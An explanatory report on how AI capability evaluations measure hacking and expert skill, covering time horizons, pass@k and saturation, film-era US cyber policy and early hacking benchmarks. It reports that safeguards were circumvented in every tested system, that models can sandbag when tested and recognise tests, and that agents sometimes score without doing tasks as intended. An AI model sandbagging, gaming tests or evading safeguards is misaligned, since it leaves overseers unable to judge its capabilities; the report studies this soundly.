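# What evaluations show about AI hacking, scientific discovery and expert reasoning

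## What the tests measure and how to read a score

AI capability evaluations test what an AI system can do. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and independent research groups have used them to measure how well AI systems hack into computers, answer questions that normally require an expert, and contribute to science. Companies use the results to decide what precautions a new system needs, and governments use them to judge how fast the risks are growing.

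Most of these tests are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in text. On its own, a model answers a question and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, read the results and work towards a goal through many steps without human help. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on the scaffold raised one model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself.

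### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a list of expert questions with known answers. AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as laboratory technique and experiment design. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI reports model scores relative to those figures, so a model "60% better" than the biologists gets about 61% of the questions right (38 × 1.6), not 98%.

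A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle. The agent attacks a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a computer can check automatically. AISI sorts its CTFs into four tiers by how much experience a human would need to solve them, and the top tier typically requires more than ten years.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must complete a whole attack, not a single puzzle. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Evaluators can report the average number of steps an agent completes or the share of runs in which it completes all of them, and these two measures can give very different impressions of the same agent.

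Unsolved problems have no answer key, so proposed solutions have to be judged some other way. Formal proofs work well in mathematics because they are written so that a computer can check every step. Other fields rely on experiments or expert panels, which are slow. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, had models design new AI evaluations, which its staff then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. However, they rated newer models as borderline acceptable on such tasks, while models from a year earlier had clearly fallen short.

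### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

In hacking results, vulnerability discovery means finding a security weakness in software, while exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to misuse the software. A complete attack requires both, and usually also requires moving from machine to machine until the attacker reaches something of value.

A test result for one ability does not establish another, and the test's design often shows why. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes about fifteen hacking benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), most of which measure exploit development. In one of them, CyberGym, the model receives a written description of a past flaw and has to make the program crash. A high score is good evidence that the model can exploit flaws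 but almost no evidence of whether it would have found them unaided. Epoch AI therefore judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a large advance in exploit development but left open how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

Predicting complete attacks from single skills is just as uncertain. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and one failed step ends the run. It finishes only 19% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. Real agents can often go back and retry a step, so this calculation understates their chances, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. Even a completed attack is limited evidence, because the two ranges that AISI used in spring 2026 had no defenders and the agent started with a foothold inside the network.

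### Success rates, and how little ten runs settle

Models give different answers on different attempts, so evaluators run the same task several times. The success rate per attempt, written pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. The other common measure is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, written pass@10 for ten attempts.

A model's success rate on a single attempt can be much lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing ten in a row is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is therefore about 97%.

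Published results use different conventions. In Epoch AI's list, AISI's CTF scores are pass@1, Anthropic's benchmark of flawed financial contracts uses pass@8, and OpenAI reports pass@12 on its CTFs and pass@16 on its ranges. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 10% under pass@1, 72% under pass@12 and 81% under pass@16. Which score matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can keep trying, while an intruder in a monitored network may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off.

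How much repeated attempts help depends heavily on whether they are independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would bring the agent's success rate close to 100%. With the actual split, ten attempts bring it to about two thirds, because repetition doesn't help on tasks the agent cannot do.

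Small samples also make scores uncertain. Range runs are long and expensive, and evaluators often do only ten. Three successes in ten suggest a rate of 30%, but a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 11% to 60%. Six successes in ten give an interval from 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Two models that each have a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about one such comparison out of four. A model that fails all ten runs may still be able to succeed, since a model with a true rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%.

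A ten-run result is still useful. If no model has ever finished a range and one then finishes it in three of the ten runs, that model can clearly carry out the attack. The result is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed.

### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on the test, so 40% on one benchmark cannot be compared with 70% on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, based on how long a task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

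The METR team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a human seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the longest took many hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the team set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful ones, an average that a single very slow attempt does not distort much. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Finally the team fitted a curve for each agent:

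$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The fit gives the horizon *h* and a slope *β*, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length counts as the same step, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

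An invented example shows the fit at work. An agent tries three groups of tasks and succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts at 30 minutes, 4 of 8 at two hours and 2 of 8 at eight hours. The curve that fits these results has a horizon of two hours and a slope of about 0.55 per doubling. It gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
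| 1 hour | 63% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 37% |
| 8 hours | 25% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 21 minutes, which is this agent's 80% horizon, compared with a 50% horizon of two hours. That gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A headline that leaves out the percentage is therefore hard to interpret. If a successor doubles the 50% horizon to four hours with the same slope, the chance of success on a two-hour task rises only from 50% to 63%.

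For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. AISI applies the method to hacking tasks, usually at an 80% success rate, and has also found doubling times measured in months.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't apply to others. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

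The human in the definition is also assumed to be skilled but new to the project. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

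These human baselines are the weakest part of the measurement. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its staff timed experts on just over a third of the hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3.

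The trend is more reliable than any single point on it, but equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time a human needs. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

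### Token budgets and saturation

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use in one attempt, and is a rough measure of computing effort. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons. One result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with that budget and AISI's setup, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving with more, especially for recent models. Scores at a fixed budget are therefore useful for comparing models, but a well-funded user might get better results than they show.

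AISI keeps the low limit partly because, without it, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. This problem is called saturation, which means the best scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. AISI's time-horizon collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. So few failures give little evidence of the task length at which success rates start to fall.

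A published estimate can be very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

A test can saturate well below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, but its creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of them permit the result the test requires. A model that scores 60% could therefore be close to the highest achievable score. Two models that tie on a saturated test may differ a great deal in ability, and newer, harder tests may be needed to show the difference.

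### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

If test questions or their solutions get into a model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination, and it inflates scores. They usually try to prevent it by keeping their tests secret. AISI keeps its question sets private, and METR runs its private tasks only through providers that agree to retain no data.

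Even a secret test can overstate real-world performance, because companies train models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. METR observed that it is hard to build an automatically graded test that avoids this, because its tasks must be more realistic than the companies' own training material. Agents also sometimes score points without doing the task as intended. METR uses software and human reviewers to find these runs, then rescores them.

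Test awareness can also lower scores. Research reviewed by AISI shows that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which AISI calls sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, and that detection methods are less accurate on complex tasks. It had not seen any model sandbag unprompted in its tests, which covered models released up to October 2025. Test awareness also weakens evidence about behaviour, since a model may act more carefully when it suspects it is being tested. In tests of ability, sandbagging cannot explain a high score, but it is one of several possible explanations for a low one.

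### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Companies train the models they release to refuse harmful requests, and add filters that block such requests. A refusal on a hacking task counts as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. Evaluators who want to measure the underlying ability therefore test models without these safeguards where the developer lets them.

The underlying ability matters because safeguards can fail. AISI found ways around them in every system it tested, though one system took an expert 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, users can cheaply remove the safeguards entirely. A test without safeguards therefore estimates what a determined attacker might eventually obtain, not what an ordinary customer gets from the public version. News reports often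 confuse the two.

Such measurements also help determine whether AI has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer or a law names in advance as a trigger for extra precautions, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is one example. This is difficult because thresholds usually describe real-world abilities, while the evidence comes from simplified tests. AISI states that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well the measured skills would work against defended systems.

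Sampling error also makes a score harder to interpret. Suppose a company promises extra precautions once a model can complete a range in half of its attempts, and the model succeeds in three out of ten. The 95% confidence interval runs up to 60%, so the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would rule it out at the same confidence level, but only for the scaffold and token budget tested.

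## 1983 to 2023: films that reached presidents before AI hacking could be measured

AI capability tests are only a few years old, and governments made policy on hacking, and then on AI, before they had any test results to consult. Two US presidents each watched a film about a dangerous computer and later signed a policy on the same subject. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Commentators have credited both films with prompting the policies. There is good evidence that *WarGames* brought an existing concern to Reagan's attention, but the only evidence for *Dead Reckoning*'s influence is one remark by an aide.

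### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, Matthew Broderick plays a teenager who dials into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), mistakes its nuclear war program for a new game and nearly starts a real war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange the screening.

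*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he turned to General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out, and a week later he told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think."

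Months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the text of the directive, describes computer and communications systems as "highly susceptible to interception". It warns that foreign nations were already exploiting them extensively and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. The directive gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's own. The NSA's director became "National Manager" for the security of these systems, with authority to examine government computers for weaknesses and approve security standards.

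Outside government, the directive only required officials to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the private sector, though Kaplan writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private individuals. It still gave the NSA, a secretive spy agency, a say in civilian computing, and Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got Congress to pass a law overriding it. According to a letter from the National Security Council (1992), the president signed a revised directive in July 1990.

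### Who already knew

In Kaplan's account, the concern predates the film. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank, wrote a paper on the risks of computer networks. The Defense Department was about to launch the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Ware warned that once people could reach a network from many unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and take secret files. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that the team building the ARPAnet compared a security requirement to telling the Wright brothers that their first plane had to carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. The team also thought the Russians were decades away from being able to exploit the weakness.

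Ware later advised the film's writers, Lasker and Walter Parkes. They wanted their hero to reach NORAD's computer by telephone, but doubted that the military would leave such a machine connected. Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD's real computer, told them the plot was plausible because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open.

Vessey had passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official who had been an NSA analyst and was a longtime friend of Ware's. Latham knew that the NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems for years, and reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. So he could answer within a week, without a new investigation. The answer Vessey gave Reagan does not independently confirm the film's premise, because both relied on the same small group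 of experts.

It is harder to tell whether the film caused the directive. The CIA has released an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the Camp David screening, and worked from an NSA draft that extended the old policy to computers. The CIA official who wrote the note called this a significant change of scope and the NSA's new role controversial.

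The timing fits Kaplan's account, and Reagan had asked specifically about computers. But neither the draft nor the note mentions the film, and NSA staff who had worried about computers for years could have added them in a routine revision. Real break-ins were also in the news. The 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, had got into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and allegedly at a New York cancer hospital. A House subcommittee held hearings on these cases that autumn and called for a national policy. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found the directive broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations. A similar directive would probably have come without *WarGames*, though perhaps later and with less attention from the president.

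Mark Weinberg, then an assistant White House press secretary, was at the screening. He told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether the plot could really happen, and he remembers the film mainly as a warning about accidental nuclear war. He confirms that Reagan later raised the film with members of Congress, but rejects the idea that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. That doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security.

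The best-supported reading is that the film brought Ware's warning to someone who could act on it, sixteen years after he wrote it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in the film industry, calls it the "WarGames effect" when scientific advisers use a frightening film to win support for a cause. Ware is an imperfect example because the screenwriters approached him, and he seems only to have answered their questions.

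### The computer crime law

Congress was interested in computer crime before *WarGames* opened, so the chronology doesn't support crediting the film directly with the first federal law against hacking, as some writers do. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) attributes both that law and new security arrangements at the Defense Department to Reagan's question. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) traces congressional interest in computer crime back to at least the 1970s. The hearing published as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) took place on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

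The film did give Congress a vivid example. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials showed a clip from it when examining the Milwaukee break-ins, according to the subcommittee's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). Its first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. When a congressman asked him when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, Patrick replied, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The intruders had got into the Los Alamos computers because nobody had changed the manufacturer's standard password. They then created an account there under the name "Joshua", the password in the film.

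The subcommittee found that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, and that the media paid too much attention to outside hackers. Congress nevertheless legislated against intruders. A House report cited *WarGames* in arguing that a law was needed, and the resulting act of 1984 created three federal offences: unauthorised access to obtain national security information, unauthorised access to obtain financial information, and trespassing in a government computer to use, change, destroy or disclose what was there. The Justice Department complained that the act made prosecutions difficult, and Congress substantially rewrote it in 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1986 version, with many later amendments, is still the main federal law on computer misuse.

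The directive and the law both deal with the teenager's break-in, but not with the film's other danger, a machine that runs a nuclear war as a game.

### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

Forty years later, the concern was AI itself. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to create standards for making AI systems safe before their release. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published by the Associated Press on the day of the signing, described how the order came about. By far its most widely repeated detail was that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning*, a film in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew, during a weekend at Camp David.

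Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. He told the Associated Press, "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI before ..." The remark is half joking and implies that Biden was already worried. In it, Reed doesn't mention any part of the order that changed because of the film.

The same report names many other influences:

- Biden had seen AI-generated fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard of voice cloning that needs only three seconds of a person's speech.
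- His science advisers and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings.
- Scientists had told him about possible benefits, including better models of extreme weather.
- He believed that the government had acted too late on social media.
- Labour and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to address harms that AI was already causing.

Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritise the order's rules on labelling AI-generated content. They report no such link for the film. The film is also unlikely to have started Biden's interest in AI, because *Dead Reckoning* premiered on 12 July 2023 and he had already met civil society groups in San Francisco in June to discuss AI, telling them to take as long as they needed.

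Two days after the signing, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023) presented the film as that factor and stated that it had helped inspire the order. The article's only evidence was Reed's remark. Further down, Hagy and Jones noted that the date of the viewing was unclear, that the order had been months in the making, and that AI had impressed and alarmed Biden before he saw the film.

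The evidence that a film influenced policy is much stronger for Reagan than for Biden. Reagan asked a specific question in front of witnesses, an official had to answer it, and a drafting group was at work within three months. Nobody has described a comparable sequence for Biden. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

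### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Anecdotes about presidents are a poor basis for generalising about fiction and policy. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied the link more systematically in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading advocates in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and observed major campaign events. She noted that other scholars had often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but had rarely checked it against observation.

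Carpenter's work builds on what political scientists call constitutive theories. These can be used to study how films such as *The Terminator* supply the images and vocabulary that make a "killer robot" a recognisable political issue. A causal theory would instead be used to study whether watching the film led someone to campaign against autonomous weapons. Fiction can matter a great deal in the constitutive sense even if no campaigner ever got the idea from a film.

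Journalists drew on such films in press coverage that Carpenter cites. The Economist ran a piece called "Terminator or Robocop?" in 2013, and the Wall Street Journal ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" in 2014. The campaign also used such references, as in a 2014 article for its website by Mary Wareham, one of its leaders, called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

*WarGames* both prompted a president to ask a specific question and gave members of Congress a common picture of what a hacker was. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test how much fiction affects the wider public's views, which interviews with campaigners cannot show.

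### Policy without measurements

In 1983, officials had expert opinion and secret experience, but very little data. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials listed the lack of reliable statistics on computer abuse among its main findings. An FBI official testified that the bureau had no objective standard for measuring trends in computer crime because there was no agreed definition. Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International, had collected 1,100 cases, but most had come to light by accident, and he wondered how many clever offenders had never been caught. Latham's answer to Reagan had the same limitation. He had learned from NSA operations abroad that break-ins were possible, but not how many American systems an intruder could enter or how much skill it would take.

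Interest faded after the directive. Kaplan says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that it revived around 1997, when an NSA team broke into the Defense Department's networks as an exercise, using only commercially available equipment. The team intercepted messages, sent forged emails and shut down fax lines. Real intrusions followed within months, first by two teenagers in California and then by the Russian government. The exercise gave officials direct evidence about their own networks, which neither Ware's paper nor the film could provide.

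Biden's advisers were in a similar position with AI in 2023. Reed described demonstrations of fake pictures, bad poems and cloned voices. These showed what AI could produce, but not whether a model could break into a computer network, how often it would succeed or how quickly it was improving. Evaluators had barely begun to measure AI hacking when the order called for companies to share their test results.

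## 2023 to 2025: the first measurements of AI hacking

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It began testing frontier models that November, the month after Biden signed his executive order on AI, and its early testing plan concentrated on two kinds of misuse, one involving hacking and the other chemistry and biology. Over the next two years, evaluators moved from asking chatbots questions about security to testing agents on puzzles, then on real software with known flaws, and finally on small simulated networks. Later models have overtaken all those scored in this period, usually by a wide margin.

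### From quizzes to puzzles

Knowledge was the easiest thing to test. Some researchers asked models questions about general security topics, and others gave them short pieces of flawed code to exploit. The question tests give little evidence of what a model can do, because the model answers them without using a computer.

Capture-the-flag tasks fixed that, and the first open collections came from student competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes two. InterCode-CTF took its tasks from a contest for high-school students, and its creators solved them in an average of 3.5 minutes. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues at New York University built a harder set of 200 tasks from a contest for university students. Anthropic's Claude 3 beat the median human score on that contest's 2022 final but got no points on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data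 ended. The most likely explanation is that the model had seen solutions to the 2022 puzzles, though the finals may also have differed in difficulty.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its first published tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Five publicly available models could solve simple, high-school-level hacking puzzles but struggled with university-level ones. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes work out how a program functioned from its compiled file, but they made no progress in any other category. They did about as well on AISI's private puzzles, so leaked solutions probably don't explain these scores.

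### Cybench

AISI and OpenAI kept their harder puzzles private, so Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University assembled a public set at professional level, called Cybench. It came out in August 2024 with 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering areas such as cryptography and web security. For each task, the agent receives a short description, some starting files and a Linux computer with standard security tools. Some tasks also include a practice server to attack. The agent must find the flag to succeed, and the main score gives no credit for partial progress.

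Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They come from the fastest teams, so a typical professional working alone would usually need longer.

Cybench gave eight models one attempt at each of 40 hacking tasks, with at most 15 steps per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven tasks (17.5%). OpenAI's GPT-4o solved five, and the weakest model solved two. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

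Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into intermediate questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview got 47% of the available credit on these questions but solved only 10% of whole tasks unaided. Models could evidently do many of the parts but not combine them, even though the questions pointed them in the right direction.

Cybench separated the best models for about 18 months, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stay relevant for years. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks and reported success rates per attempt of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved every task at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic then declared the test saturated. *Section 3*, a summary of the company's later report on Mythos Preview, gives both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 100% on a subset of 35 tasks, so Cybench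 could no longer distinguish them. The same summary gives Opus 4.5 a score of 89%, ten points above Anthropic's earlier figure, which is a good reason not to compare Cybench scores across reports too closely.

Memorization of solutions may also account for some of the rise. In 2024 nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of almost every model tested. By 2026 all of the tasks were well over a year old, and the competitions had published detailed solutions. Memorization probably doesn't account for most of the rise, because scores also climbed steeply on AISI's private tasks.

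### Tests built from real software

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real software, which is larger and messier than the invented puzzles used in competitions. It uses 40 flaws in web applications from the US government's public vulnerability database, each with a severity rating of at least 9 out of 10. The applications are installed on isolated test machines. The agent receives the application's address and a list of eight outcomes, such as reading a protected database or logging in as the administrator. It succeeds if it achieves any one of them, which grading software checks automatically. In the harder "zero-day" setting the agent must find a flaw itself, while in the "one-day" setting it also receives the published description.

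The first results, from March 2025, were low, but the paper reports them inconsistently. The abstract gives a best score of 13%, while the results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tabulates published scores, lists nothing above 12.5% for the original experiments. By any of these figures, agents running on GPT-4o failed on at least three quarters of the flaws.

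Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported a score of 90% in CVE-Bench's zero-day setting, against 87% for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. By early 2026, OpenAI's best models scored too closely on CVE-Bench to tell apart. Doroshenko listed GPT-5.5 at 93.1% in a newsletter that June.

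The grading had problems too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten widely used agent tests and found faults that could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. It used CVE-Bench to demonstrate better practice, and version 2.0 included the resulting fixes. OpenAI's 90% score comes from version 1.0, so it isn't directly comparable with version 2.0 scores.

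Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticised existing tests as too small, since none had more than 200 tasks. Their own test, *CyberGym*, has 1,507, each based on a past flaw in one of 188 open-source projects. Google's automated testing service had found the flaws, and the projects had since fixed them. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, so an unrelated crash earns no credit. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

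CyberGym covers only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, because standard tools can detect these reliably. It leaves out most of the web flaws in CVE-Bench, so the two tests measure fairly different skills.

In the 2025 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Models trained for software engineering scored 2% or less, so success at ordinary programming tasks poorly predicted success at reproducing flaws. The agents mostly solved the simpler cases, which needed short inputs and few steps. They also found 34 previously unknown flaws, including those from a separate open-ended search.

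CyberGym still distinguished between models in spring 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions lists 51% for Opus 4.5 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, but warns that the original scores came from 300 of the tasks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview score covers all 1,507. Less room was left for higher scores, however, and Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. In June 2026, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor with 920 flaws, which agents have to discover, demonstrate and repair. Agents no longer get a description of what to look for, which was the biggest help in the original.

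All three benchmarks went from very hard to nearly solved in under two years. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### What AISI reported in December 2025

No public benchmark stayed in use long enough to give a continuous record. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. AISI sorts hacking tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner and expert.

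In late 2023 the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks. The figure was just over 10% in early 2024, according to the report's summary, and had reached 50% by 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. One solved task would be enough to meet that standard, so it doesn't show reliable expert performance. According to Ben's Bites, a digest of AI news, no model could finish an expert-level task before April 2025. About a year later, Mythos Preview was succeeding 73% of the time.

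AISI also measured progress by task length. In early 2023, models had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance on tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this task length doubled roughly every eight months and called that doubling time an upper bound, so the true pace could be faster. The estimate relies on experts' guesses of how long the tasks would take a human.

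The choice of scaffold was another reason to think that the figures understated what models could do. On one set of hacking tasks, AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that its ordinary scaffold needed. An attacker with a better scaffold could therefore get the same results with much less computing, without waiting for a new model.

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable at hacking but below "High", the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, and predicted further rapid gains. With GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach that level. Progress did continue, and the eight-month estimate of the doubling time proved too long. By February 2026, AISI had revised it to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length grows to about 2.8 times its starting value at the earlier rate and about 5.9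 times at the revised one.

### From puzzles to a whole attack

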